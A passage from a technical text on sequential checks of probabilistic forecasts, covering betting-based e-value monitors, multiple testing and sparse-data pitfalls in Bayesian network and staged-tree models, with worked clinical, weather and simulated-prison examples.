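The last row follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which Dawid and Vovk include among their criteria for judging forecasts. Let $V$ be the sum of the forecast variances $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the forecasts are right and $V$ keeps growing, the peaks of the calibration statistic keep returning to about $\sqrt{2\ln\ln V}$. This level rises without limit, so the statistic eventually crosses any fixed threshold. The rise is slow, from 1.97 at $V$ = 1,000 to 2.29 at $V$ = 1,000,000.

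Simulations give similar rates. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin 10,000 times and tested for fairness after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one test statistic exceeded 1.96 in 16.5 percent of the runs. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters and compared them with a 5 percent test after 600 outcomes. Letting the checker stop early at 150, 300 or 450 outcomes raised the false alarm rate to 12 percent. The highest rate in their simulations was 15 percent.

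Someone who plans the checks in advance can keep using Z with a higher threshold. For five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 2.41 brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5 percent. This doesn't help someone who wants to check whenever a result seems worrying.

The number of monitors matters just as much. If someone reads 20 well-fitting monitors once each, the expected number of false signals is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If they read each monitor ten times, the expected number that signal at least once is about 20 × 0.19 = 3.8. For the 114 table rows of the heart-disease network, these numbers are 5.7 and about 22. They hold whether or not the monitors are independent.

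### Betting at the forecaster's odds

A different kind of monitor allows a look after every outcome. It tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against the forecasts.

1. The gambler starts with a capital of 1.
2. The forecaster issues a probability $p(k)$ for each possible outcome $k$.
3. Before the outcome is known, the gambler chooses a rival forecast $q(k)$, using only what has happened so far.
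4. When outcome $y$ occurs, the capital is multiplied by $q(y)/p(y)$.
5. The gambler carries the capital forward to the next step and never adds to it. The monitor signals if the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

Suppose the forecaster gives a complication a probability of 0.02 and the gambler thinks 0.05 is right. At the forecaster's odds, a ticket that pays 1 if the complication occurs costs 0.02. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and buys 1.53 tickets for 0.03. A complication raises the capital to 2.5, which is 0.05/0.02. Otherwise the capital falls to 0.969, which is 0.95/0.98.

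If the forecast is right, the expected multiplier is

$$\sum_k p(k)\,\frac{q(k)}{p(k)} = \sum_k q(k) = 1,$$

so on average the gambler gains nothing. A non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when a hypothesis holds is an *e-value* for testing that hypothesis. Each multiplier is therefore an e-value for the hypothesis that the forecasts are right, and so is the capital after any number of steps.

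The guarantee for repeated looks comes from *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. To prove it, suppose the forecasts are right and the gambler stops betting as soon as the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. Each bet has an expected multiplier of 1 whatever happened earlier, so the expected capital after $n$ steps is still 1. The capital is never negative, and it is at least $1/\alpha$ in every run that has reached the threshold. Therefore

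$$1 \ge P(\text{threshold reached by step } n) \times \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

and the probability of reaching the threshold by step $n$ is at most $\alpha$. This holds for every $n$, so the chance of ever reaching it is also at most $\alpha$.

The proof uses no normal approximation and holds for any number of outcomes. The checker can look at any time, stop for any reason based on the results so far, and resume later. In *Bayes with No Shame*, a betting test of the same fair coin gave a false alarm in 3.1 percent of the runs.

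### The farthingale and the likelihood ratio

Dawid and Vovk described this gambler in 1999 and called the sequence of capitals a *farthingale*. It starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected next value under the issued forecast equal to its current value. An ordinary martingale has this last property under a separately specified joint distribution. A farthingale fits the prequential principle because it needs only the forecasts as they are issued. More recent papers usually call the gambler's capital a *test martingale*.

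If the forecaster's probabilities come from a joint distribution $P$ and the rival's from a joint distribution $Q$, the multipliers combine into

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \frac{q_i(x_i)}{p_i(x_i)} = \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)},$$

which is a likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is the forecaster's total penalty minus the rival's. Anyone who already plots the running difference between a model and a reference forecaster can therefore turn the plot into a betting monitor by drawing a line at ln 20 = 3.00, or at ln 100 = 4.61 for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

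For the babies with birth asphyxia, for example, the expert's fixed estimates had a total penalty of 57.3, compared with 43.8 for the reference prior. A gambler who used the reference forecasts to bet against the fixed estimates would have ended with a capital of about 700,000. Z for these estimates was only about 2.5, because the expert's error on persistent foetal circulation barely affected it.

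### Two complications in twenty patients

Suppose the forecaster says 0.02 for every patient, the rival says 0.05, and two of the first 20 patients have complications. The capital is then

$$2.5^2 \times 0.969^{18} \approx 3.6,$$

far short of 20. It would take four complications in 20 patients to pass the threshold, with a capital of about 24. The final capital doesn't depend on which patients had the complications, but the highest capital along the way does. If they were the first two patients, it would have peaked at 6.25.

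How quickly the capital grows depends on the rival. If the true rate is 0.05 and the rival says 0.05, the logarithm of the capital increases by an average of

$$0.05\ln 2.5 + 0.95\ln 0.969 = 0.0163$$

per patient, and at that rate it takes about 184 patients to reach ln 20. The table shows this number for two rivals and two true rates.

| Rival's forecast | True rate 0.05 | True rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
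| 0.05 | 184 patients | 47 patients |
| 0.10 | no growth | 36 patients |

The rival who says 0.10 does best if the true rate is 0.10, but makes no money if it is 0.05, even though the forecaster is still badly wrong. Both rivals lose money if the true rate is below 0.02.

A checker who doesn't know what the fault will be can split the initial capital among several rivals, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. With half the money on each of two rivals, the total is always at least half of what it would have been with all the money on the better one. The loss is therefore at most ln 2 = 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, and making it up takes at most about 43 more patients in the slowest case in the table. The checker could also use a rival that learns from the outcomes, but its early forecasts will be poor and will reduce the capital before its later ones increase it.

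### Testing whether a rival is better

A capital of 20 is evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are wrong, but the rival's may be wrong too. Henzi and Ziegel test whether the rival is better by betting against a different probability.

For a yes-or-no event with forecasts $p < q$, there is a break-even probability $\kappa$ at which both forecasters have the same expected penalty. For the Brier score it is the midpoint of $p$ and $q$. For the logarithmic score it is

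$$\kappa = \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\bigg/\ln\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}.$$

Forecaster $p$ is at least as good as forecaster $q$ as long as the true probability is no higher than $\kappa$. The gambler therefore multiplies the capital by $q/\kappa$ when the event occurs and by $(1-q)/(1-\kappa)$ when it doesn't. With forecasts of 0.02 and 0.05 and the logarithmic score, $\kappa$ is 0.033, so a complication multiplies the capital by 1.52 instead of 2.5. Two complications in 20 patients give a capital of only 1.7. The data are even weaker evidence about which forecaster is better than about whether 0.02 is right.

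The gambler can also bet on a probability other than $q$. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations with the Brier score, betting on the value halfway between $\kappa$ and $q$ worked much better than betting on $q$. An ordinary t-test at a fixed sample size generally detected real differences more often than any of the bets.

Henzi and Ziegel then compared three statistical methods for correcting rain forecasts at the Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich airports. They fitted the methods to the first half of data running from 2007 to the start of 2017 and tested them on the second half, with forecasts one to five days ahead. One method, isotonic distributional regression (IDR), assumes only that the chance of rain rises with the amount that the weather models predict. The other two are versions of a censored logistic regression, one with and one without the spread among the weather models'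 predictions as an additional input.

The bets and the classical tests mostly led to the same conclusions. For one-day forecasts, with a capital of 10 as the threshold for rejection, the claim that the simpler regression was at least as good as IDR would have been rejected after 9 percent of the test data in Brussels, 27 percent in Frankfurt and 85 percent in Zurich.

A classical test and an e-value can seem to contradict each other because they test different hypotheses. For one-day forecasts in Brussels, the simpler regression had an average Brier score of 0.118, against 0.117 for the version with the spread. The classical test gave a p-value of 0.07, which is not significant at the 5 percent level, yet the e-value was above 100. The classical test checks for a difference in average scores, whereas the e-value tests the hypothesis that the simpler regression is at least as good on *every*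 day. A large e-value is therefore evidence only that the simpler regression is worse on some days.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, object that few people believe such a strong claim, so rejecting it may not be very informative. They instead test whether one forecaster is better on average over time, and provide a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that contain the true average difference at all times with, say, 95 percent probability. They applied it to forecasts of 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the forecasts implied by Las Vegas betting odds had generally done better on average than the website FiveThirtyEight's. Their main results require a score with an upper limit, such as the Brier score, so they do not directly cover the logarithmic score.

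### Betting on calibration

A checker can also bet against a forecaster's calibration without another set of forecasts. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel bet on the values $u$ of the probability integral transform, which should be independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The checker chooses another density for the next value, then multiplies the capital by the height of that density at the observed $u$. If earlier values have piled up near 1, for example, the checker might choose the density $2u$. A value of 0.9 then multiplies the capital by 1.8, and a value of 0.2 by 0.4.

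The team fits this density to past values at each step, either as a beta distribution or as a smoothed histogram. The beta distribution can represent forecasts that are too high, too low, too wide or too narrow. A multiplier of zero would wipe out the capital permanently, so the gambler doesn't bet on the first ten values, the monitor skips values of exactly 0 or 1, and the smoothed version always holds back a small part of the capital.

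In simulations with 360 outcomes, the beta version was better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at detecting forecasts with the wrong spread, but worse at detecting forecasts that were too high or too low. These results assume that the checker stops as soon as the capital reaches 20, and a checker who looked only at the final capital would miss more faults.

The team also monitored forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations from 2009 to March 2014. The gambler used the first year only to estimate a density. For one-day wind forecasts in Schwerin, the gambler's capital passed 10 million at the end of 2011 and later fell almost to zero. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed at the end of 2011, and the gambler's bets began to lose. The two errors largely cancelled in the histogram of $u$, which looked nearly flat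 over the whole period.

The signal from 2011 remains valid, because under correct forecasts the chance that the capital ever reaches 10 million is at most 1 in 10 million. The later decline in capital doesn't mean that the forecasts improved. On the island of Helgoland, by contrast, the capital for one-day temperature forecasts rose mainly in the first half of each year, when the forecasts were biased. They were fairly well calibrated for the rest of the year, so the plot suggests a seasonal fault that the forecasters could correct.

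Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found similar patterns when they applied nine forecasting models to past data from the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. For one-month forecasts of euro-area inflation from a dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common factors, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test over the full period gave a p-value of 0.815. But the gambler's capital, after staying near 1 for most of the period, rose sharply from late 2022 and reached about 10 million because the forecasts were too narrow during the surge in inflation.

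The bets can be slow to adapt. The same model's forecasts for the United States were too wide in the 1990s, and the capital rose to about 10,000. In the early 2000s the forecasts were too narrow, but the gambler was still betting that they were too wide, so the capital fell.

### What the gambler knows

A gambler can detect some faults only with the right information. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts of a single quantile, such as the level that a shop's sales should fall below on 70 percent of days. The gambler bets on whether sales will fall below the forecast.

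Suppose sales stay below the forecast on 50 percent of promotion days and 80 percent of other days, and a third of all days have promotions. The overall frequency is then exactly 70 percent, as predicted. If promotion days are scattered at random, a gambler who doesn't know which days they are can't exploit the difference. A gambler who knows the dates and the true frequency can multiply the capital by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 when sales on a promotion day exceed the forecast, and by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 when they don't. At the average growth rate, the capital reaches 20 times its starting value after about 34 promotion days.

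Antonov and colleagues tested forecasts from Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, for shops in the Rossmann chain. For the middle quantiles, bets that ignored the calendar rarely rejected the forecasts, while bets that used promotions and Saturdays revealed faults. Both kinds of bet control the rate of false alarms. But if a bet uses information the forecaster didn't have, a rejection doesn't show that the forecaster used its own information badly.

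### The cost of looking at any time

The freedom to stop at any time makes faults harder to detect. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that when the schedule of checks is known in advance, a test designed for that schedule can be more powerful than comparing the e-value with a single threshold. Someone who will check the forecasts only once a year, on a fixed date, may therefore do better with Z and an adjusted threshold, if there are enough outcomes for the normal approximation.

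When outcomes arrive late, the test needs more data to detect bad forecasts. If the forecasts are for three days ahead, the gambler has other bets open when each outcome arrives, so the simple product no longer guarantees the limit on false alarms. The usual solution is to divide the forecasts into three series: days 1, 4, 7 and so on; days 2, 5, 8 and so on; and days 3, 6, 9 and so on. Within each series, every outcome is known before the next forecast, so the gambler can multiply as before. The final e-value is the average of the three capitals.

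Stopping at any time requires a further adjustment for forecasts $h$ steps ahead, with $h$ greater than 1. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel average the highest capital each series has reached and multiply the threshold by $e\ln h$. A threshold of 20 becomes about 60 for three steps and 135 for twelve. Each series also provides far fewer outcomes to learn from. For example, 175 monthly forecasts, each for a year ahead, leave only about 15 for each of the twelve series.

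The airport data show this loss of power. For five-day forecasts in Brussels, the regression with the spread had an average Brier score of 0.161, against 0.171 for IDR. The classical p-value was 0.0002, but the e-value was only 17. Grob and colleagues also found that many of their e-values lost power at longer horizons, in some cases while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still rejected the forecasts. However, that test assumes independent values, and the values from forecasts for overlapping periods aren't independent, so its rejections may be overconfident.

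### Many monitors at once

With $K$ monitors, the simplest rule is to raise the threshold from $1/\alpha$ to $K/\alpha$. Each well-fitting monitor then has at most an $\alpha/K$ chance of ever signalling, so the chance of any false signal is at most $\alpha$, however the monitors depend on each other. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the threshold is 400 for 20 monitors and 2,280 for the 114 rows of the heart-disease network. These thresholds correspond to leads of 5.99 and 7.73 on the penalty scale, compared with 3.00 for a single monitor.

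The capitals can also be combined to test whether all the monitored parts are right. Their average is always a valid e-value. For the rows of a Bayesian network with complete data, their product is valid too, because it is the likelihood ratio for the whole network. The product is better when many rows have small faults, but the average is safer when only a few rows are wrong, because losses on the other rows can shrink the product. For example, if two of 20 rows have a capital of 5 and the others have 1, the product is 25 and the average is 1.4. If the other 18 rows have each fallen to 0.8, the product is 0.45 and the average is 1.2.

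A checker with dozens of monitors may accept a few false signals as long as most signals are real. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of signals that are false, where the share is zero if there are no signals. The e-BH procedure, an adaptation of the Benjamini–Hochberg method, keeps this rate at or below $\alpha$. It sorts the capitals of the $K$ monitors from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th capital is at least $K/(k\alpha)$, and signals for the top $k$ monitors.

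For 20 monitors and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the thresholds start at 400, 200, 133 and 100. Suppose the four largest capitals are 500, 210, 140 and 90, and the rest are below 5. Only the first three meet their thresholds, so three monitors signal. If the threshold were 400 for every monitor, only one would signal.

The e-BH procedure's guarantee holds however the monitors depend on each other if the stopping time is fixed in advance. In *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out that if the checker instead decides when to stop as the data arrive, each bet has to remain fair given everything that influences that decision, including the data in the other monitors. Suppose one monitor scores forecasts of patients' diagnoses, and another records the treatments they receive. If the treatments arrive first, they reveal some of the diagnoses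 that the first monitor has not yet scored, and a checker who uses that information to decide when to stop can lose the guarantee. Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if each new set of outcomes depends on the past only through information that the forecasts already take into account.

Signals under e-BH can also disappear. With two monitors and $\alpha$ = 0.05, a monitor signals if its capital reaches 40, and both signal if both capitals reach 20. Suppose the capitals are 25 and 15 in March, and 15 and 25 in April. Each capital has passed 20, but never at the same time, so neither monitor signals. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that more data should never remove a signal, so the rule should use the highest capital each monitor has reached. They also show that applying e-BH directly to these maxima can break its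 guarantee on the false discovery rate. In their counterexample, the rate is about 1.08 times the intended level.

Their remedy is to shrink each maximum $M$ first, for example to $\sqrt{M}-1$. A peak of 441 then counts as only 20, and the adjustment appreciably reduced power in their simulations with 200 hypotheses. The fixed threshold of $K/\alpha$ needs no such adjustment. Once a monitor reaches this threshold, its signal stands even if its capital later falls.

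## Judging a monitor when outcomes are few

A betting monitor limits false alarms no matter how few outcomes there are. The 1.96 threshold for Z relies on the normal approximation, which can be poor even after hundreds of cases if the forecasts are close to 0 or 1.

### How much variance is enough

For yes-or-no outcomes, the number of cases matters less than the accumulated forecast variance, the sum of $p(1-p)$. A forecast of 0.5 adds 0.25 to this sum and a forecast of 0.001 adds about 0.001, so four forecasts of 0.5 add about as much as 1,000 forecasts of 0.001.

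If every forecast has the same value $p$ below 0.5, Z equals the calibration statistic, and one extra event raises it by 1 divided by the square root of the accumulated variance. One event therefore raises Z by about 1.6 when the variance is 0.4, but by only 0.2 when it is 25. At the lower variance, one patient can turn an ordinary result into an alarming one.

Dawid and Vovk suggest waiting until this sum reaches a large number $B$ and then testing only once, so repeated looks cannot raise the false alarm rate. If the sum never reaches $B$, there is no test and so no false alarm, which means the chance of a false alarm is still no more than about the normal value.

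Dawid and Vovk do not say how large $B$ should be. With $B = 25$ and forecasts of 0.02, the wait is 1,276 cases.

When the forecasts differ, a few extreme ones can dominate the logarithmic Z even if the sum is large. With 100 forecasts of 0.2 and one of 0.0001, the sum is 16, but Z rises by about 1.7 if the event with probability 0.0001 happens. It helps to calculate the largest change that any one outcome could make to Z before relying on the threshold.

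### A forecast of 2 percent

Suppose a surgeon's forecast is a 0.02 chance of complications for each of 20 patients. The expected number of complications is 0.4 and the variance is 0.392. If two patients have complications, then

$$Z = \frac{2-0.4}{\sqrt{0.392}} = 2.56.$$

Under a normal distribution, a value at least this high has a probability of about 0.005. But if the forecasts are right, the probability of two or more complications is

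$$1 - 0.98^{20} - 20 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{19} = 0.060.$$

The normal approximation therefore makes the result look more than ten times as unusual as it is.

In the other direction, Z cannot show that the surgeon is too pessimistic until there have been many more patients. Even with no complications in $n$ patients, Z is $-\sqrt{np/(1-p)}$, which is only −0.64 for 20 patients. It reaches −1.96 only when $n$ is at least $3.84(1-p)/p$, or 189 patients.

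The table shows how the check for too many complications improves with more patients. Its last column is the check's *power*, the chance of a signal when a particular fault is present, in this case a true complication rate of 0.05.

| Patients | Forecast variance | Complications needed for Z above 1.96 | Chance of a signal if 0.02 is right | Chance of a signal if the true rate is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
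| 20 | 0.39 | 2 | 6.0% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 3 | 7.8% | 46% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 5 | 5.1% | 56% |
| 200 | 3.92 | 8 | 4.9% | 79% |
| 500 | 9.80 | 17 | 2.6% | 97% |

The normal approximation gives 2.5 percent for every row of the fourth column. The true figure is two or three times as high until the variance is well above 4. It changes unevenly because the number of complications must be a whole number.

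The normal approximation also gives a quick estimate of how many patients a check needs. For 80 percent power against a true rate $p_1$ when the forecast is $p_0$, it is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

This gives 233 patients for a true rate of 0.05 and about 1,750 for a true rate of 0.03.

### No signal is not the same as a good fit

After 20 patients, a surgeon with a true complication rate of 5 percent has a 74 percent chance of not triggering the monitor. Even 20 patients without complications rule out little, because a true rate of 13.9 percent, seven times the forecast, would produce that record 5 percent of the time. If two of the 20 have complications, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from 1.2 to 31.7 percent, which includes both the forecast and a rate 15 times as high.

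Anyone who reports that a monitor gave no signal should also report what it could have detected. A report of "no signal after 20 patients, with a 26 percent chance of detecting a rate of 0.05" gives the reader no grounds for trusting the forecasts. After 500 patients, the lack of a signal is good evidence against a rate of 0.05 but hardly any against 0.025.

### The first two babies with birth asphyxia

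The heart-disease network's monitor for babies with birth asphyxia reached a Z of 2.25 after two cases. With six possible diseases per baby, two babies have only 36 possible outcomes, few enough to list. The calculation starts from the forecast that Spiegelhalter and colleagues give for the first baby, then adds that baby's disease to the prior counts, which total 4.25, to get the forecast for the second.

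Ten of the 36 outcomes give a Z above 1.96. All ten include at least one of the two rare diseases, TAPVD (the obstructed venous connection) and lung disease.

| First baby | Second baby | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent foetal circulation | TAPVD or lung disease | 2.15 | 1.6% |
| Pulmonary atresia | TAPVD or lung disease | 2.62 | 1.2% |
| TAPVD or lung disease | Persistent foetal circulation | 2.40 | 1.6% |
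| TAPVD or lung disease | Pulmonary atresia | 2.84 | 1.2% |
| TAPVD or lung disease | The other of these two | 4.53 | 0.4% |

The first row is what the team reported. Its Z is 2.15 here instead of 2.25, probably because other babies had shifted the network's forecast slightly between the two cases. It is the least extreme of the five rows, so the chance of a score at least that high is the sum of all five probabilities, 5.8 percent, whereas the normal distribution gives 1.2 percent for a Z of 2.25.

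The lowest possible score is −1.19, which occurs when both babies have transposition of the great arteries, so this monitor could not have signalled that the forecasts were too cautious.

With so few outcomes, the false alarm rate is also very sensitive to details. If a baby with tetralogy of Fallot follows one with a rare disease, Z is 1.95, just below the threshold of 1.96. Starting from the expert's original estimates instead of the slightly revised ones raises Z to 2.01 and the chance of exceeding the threshold to 8.1 percent. Someone who also checked Z after the first baby would have had a false alarm about one time in eight, because Z is 2.69 if that baby has a rare disease.

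### Six sick babies out of sixteen

Spiegelhalter and colleagues report 21 parent-child monitors. The highest Z, 2.44, was for babies with lung disease. The expert had put their chance of being sick at 0.70, but only 6 of the 16 were. Even so, the reference prior did hardly any better than the expert's.

If the expert had been certain of 0.70, the chance of six or fewer sick babies would have been 0.7 percent. But the expert gave a range of 0.50 to 0.90, which the team turned into prior counts of 3 sick and 1.25 well. A prior that weak allows for true frequencies well below 0.70, and the beta-binomial formula then gives a chance of about 12 percent. The count would therefore have been only a mild surprise to the expert, although 12 percent is not the exact significance level of Z, which also depends on the order in which the babies arrived. The result was also the most extreme of 21, and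 that many monitors should produce two or three results with a chance of 12 percent.

### The probability of one exact count

The chance of *exactly* six sick babies under the same prior is 3.8 percent, less than a third of the chance of six or fewer. A checker who compared 3.8 percent with a 5 percent threshold would have reported a fault that the data do not support.

The probability of any exact count falls as the number of cases grows, however good the forecasts are. For a roughly normal distribution, the most likely count has a probability of about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. If a forecaster correctly gives rain a probability of 0.2 on each of 400 days, the standard deviation is 8, and the chance of exactly 80 wet days is 0.05. Over 1,600 days, the most likely count has a probability of 0.025.

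Wilkerson and Smith's situation-order monitor, which forecasts each situation in a stage from the situations before it, produces probabilities of this kind. These are their results for hospital admission in six situations of the Christchurch study, with family counts from Barclay and colleagues' tables.

| Social background / economic status | Life events | Families | Probability reported |
|---|---|---|---|
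| low/high | many | 11 | 0.243 |
| low/high | average | 14 | 0.272 |
| low/high | few | 21 | 0.220 |
| low/low | few | 74 | 0.075 |
| low/low | average | 105 | 0.050 |
| low/low | many | 158 | 0.054 |

The probabilities depend mostly on how many cases the situation contains. For the 158 families, even the most likely number of admissions had a probability of only about 0.055, so the reported 0.054 is close to the maximum. A reader who mistook these probabilities for significance levels would think the fit was borderline, although it is nearly as good as possible.

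Wilkerson and Smith treated only one figure, 0.028 for the high/low families with many life events, as a sign of a fault. That figure would put the observed count only about one standard deviation from the expected count.

Wilkerson and Smith's figure seems to be wrong, though. In *A New Family of Non-Local Priors for Chain Event Graph Model Selection*, Collazo and Smith (2016) fitted a graph to the same data and estimated the chance of many life events as 14 percent in one stage and 24 percent in another. With Barclay and colleagues' counts, these estimates imply that about 33 of the 237 high/high families and 64 of the 270 high/low families had many life events. The forecast for the high/low families, based on the high/high families, would have been 38. Under that forecast, the probability of exactly 64 is 0.0007, and the probability of 64 or more is 0.003. The two situations therefore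 seem to differ, as Wilkerson and Smith concluded, and the evidence is stronger than their figure suggests.

A checker can avoid this confusion by using a tail probability, which is the probability of the observed count plus the probabilities of all counts further from the expected count on the same side. A tail probability means the same thing for 11 families as for 158. The checker should double it if a departure in either direction would count as a fault.

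### Radicalisation in a simulated prison

Wilkerson and Smith's second example has far more situations. It uses data simulated from expert judgements and public statistics about British prisons. Six variables (sex, religion, age, offence, nationality and contact with a criminal organisation) come before the outcome, which is whether a prisoner takes part in radical activity. Collazo and Smith describe what appears to be the same simulation, with 85,000 prisoners and an overall radicalisation rate of about 0.7 percent.

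The six variables have 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 combinations, and each is a situation in the tree. Wilkerson and Smith's table of stages adds up to 1,080 situations, twice as many, perhaps because they counted the two outcomes separately.

An average situation would have 157 prisoners, but the sizes vary widely. In one of the stages that Wilkerson and Smith examine, every situation has fewer than 15 prisoners, and in another, fewer than five. If the forecast for each prisoner were the overall rate of 0.7 percent, the total variance for 15 prisoners would be 0.10. One radicalised prisoner would then raise Z from −0.33 to 2.77, and this would happen by chance in 10 percent of such situations.

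Wilkerson and Smith acknowledge that "sparsity obscures the model fit", but they still look for patterns. In the first stage, all the situations in which every prisoner was radicalised involve religious British men, so they suggest giving this group a separate stage. In two other stages, all the situations with radicalised prisoners involve men, which they take as a hint that sex matters in a way the model has missed.

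How much these patterns mean depends on how many women are in each stage, which Wilkerson and Smith do not report. Women make up about 5 percent of the simulated prisoners. If they made up the same share of a stage with ten radicalised prisoners, there would be a 60 percent chance that all ten were men, even if sex made no difference. But half of the 540 situations are female, and these average 16 prisoners each, compared with 299 in the male ones. A stage made up of situations with few prisoners could therefore contain a much larger share of women. If half of its prisoners were women, the chance that all ten were men would be only 0.1 percent.

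The way Wilkerson and Smith found the patterns also weakens the evidence. The search algorithm had grouped the situations by their outcomes, and a situation with one prisoner has a radicalisation rate of either 0 or 100 percent. Wilkerson and Smith then looked for traits that the radicalised prisoners shared. Fixing the values of one or more of the six variables gives 3,455 possible descriptions, such as "religious British men". With so many to choose from, some description will often fit a handful of prisoners by chance. Since the data are simulated, comparing the suspected groups with the probabilities that generated them would show whether the patterns arose by chance.

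Collazo and Smith knew the true probabilities in their simulation. Six combinations had a radicalisation risk of 30 percent, and the rest 3 or 0.1 percent. With standard priors, the search misplaced some of the high-risk prisoners in 39 of 100 simulated data sets. Apart from one group of 209 prisoners, the mistakes involved groups of fewer than 25, in which about 12 percent happened to be radicalised.

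The standard score easily leads to such mistakes. Suppose three prisoners in a group of 25 are radicalised, a rate of 12 percent. With the prior that Collazo and Smith used, the score favours, by a factor of more than 35, putting the group in a stage with a 3 percent rate over giving it a stage of its own.

There is a sign error in Collazo and Smith's proof that a sufficiently rare situation will be merged into a large stage, however different their probabilities, even as the data grow without limit. The term that dominates as the data grow is positive whenever the probabilities differ, so it favours keeping the situation and the stage separate. The tendency of large stages to absorb a rare situation therefore disappears once that situation has enough cases of its own.

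### Exact tests and bets

When the normal approximation is poor, the most direct remedy is to calculate the exact distribution of Z, as for the two babies, or to simulate it. In a simulation, the checker draws the first outcome at random from the first forecast, updates the model, draws the second outcome from the new forecast, and so on to the end of the run. The share of 10,000 runs with a Z at least as high as the observed one estimates the tail probability.

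If the forecasts do not depend on earlier outcomes, as when the parameters are frozen, this method needs only the forecasts that were issued. If the model learns, the method also needs its forecasts for histories that never happened. The list of 36 outcomes, for example, required a forecast for the second baby after each of the five diseases that the first baby did not have. Using these extra forecasts conflicts with the weak prequential principle, and the answer can depend on them, as Dawid and Vovk's example of two models with identical records showed. The method is usually impossible with a human forecaster.

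An exact test is also less likely to detect a fault. With 20 patients and a forecast of 0.02 for each, a threshold of two complications gives a false alarm rate of 6.0 percent, so a checker who allows at most 5 percent must set the threshold at three. A gambler who bets on a probability of 0.05 needs four complications to reach a capital of 20.

| Check after 20 patients | Complications needed | Chance of a signal if 0.02 is right | Chance of a signal if the true rate is 0.05 |
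|---|---|---|---|
| Z above 1.96 | 2 | 6.0% | 26% |
| Exact test at the 5 percent level | 3 | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Betting monitor | 4 | 0.06% | 1.6% |

With only 20 patients, neither alternative has much chance of finding the fault. The betting monitor does better as patients accumulate, and by the 200th it has at least a 55 percent chance of having signalled. A single check of Z has a 79 percent chance, but the betting monitor can be checked after every patient. These figures overstate how well the betting monitor would usually do, because the gambler happens to have chosen the true rate.

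### Waiting and pooling

Waiting for more outcomes improves both the normal approximation and the power, but meanwhile people go on using forecasts that may be bad. At 200 patients a year, reaching the 1,276 patients needed for $B = 25$ would take more than six years, during which the surgeon's methods could change.

Pooling groups makes variance accumulate faster. Suppose ten hospitals each have 20 patients with a forecast of 0.02. If the true rate is 0.05 at every hospital, the pooled check has a 79 percent chance of signaling, compared with 26 percent for a single hospital's check. If only one hospital has the higher rate, the pooled check signals about 9 percent of the time, hardly more than the 5 percent expected when all the forecasts are right. Pooling therefore helps detect a fault that the groups share, but it can hide a fault in just one of them. The checker should choose the groups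 before seeing the outcomes, because grouping situations by their results tends to put unlike ones together when data are sparse.

Pooling situations into one stage also adds up their priors, as Calley and Williamson point out. If an expert gives each of ten situations a prior worth 20 earlier cases, the stage starts with a prior worth 200. That is appropriate if the expert has 200 different cases in mind, but if the same 20 are counted each time, the prior is ten times too strong and real data will be slow to correct it.

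### Stronger priors

A stronger prior steadies the early forecasts, but with few outcomes its strength can decide the result. In the earlier example of two complications in 20 patients, we can compare a forecaster who always gives 0.02 with one who starts at 0.02 and learns. If the learning forecaster's prior is worth 50 patients, the data are 1.12 times as probable under the learning forecasts as under the constant ones, which favors learning. If the prior is worth five patients, the ratio is 0.61, which favors the constant forecast, even though the patients and the starting forecast are the same.

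The choice of total prior count can also change a model's structure. *Learning the Bayesian Network Structure* (2012) describes experiments on 20 data sets in which the best-scoring network gained arrows as the total prior count rose. For several data sets, it went from no arrows to every possible arrow. In the Christchurch study, Barclay and colleagues used a total prior count of 3, and their search left the high/high families in the shared stage for life events, while Collazo and Smith's graph with a count of 12 separates them.

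*Score Equivalence for Staged Trees* (2022) argues that any automatic way of setting the prior count for an event tree can have undesirable properties. Sparse data can also weaken a prior unnoticed. *Dirichlet Bayesian Network Scores and the Maximum Relative Entropy Principle* (2017) points out that the part of a uniform prior assigned to combinations that never occur has no effect on a network's score. If only 450 of a table's 540 rows occur in the data, a total prior count of 5 acts like one of about 4.2. Two networks with different numbers of empty rows are then effectively compared under different priors. The checker should therefore repeat the comparison with several prior strengths, chosen in advance, and report whether the conclusion changes.

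Collazo and Smith propose priors that give no weight to the possibility that two separate stages have the same probabilities. To the logarithm of the Bayes factor for keeping the stages apart, these priors add

$$\ln K^* - \ln K,$$

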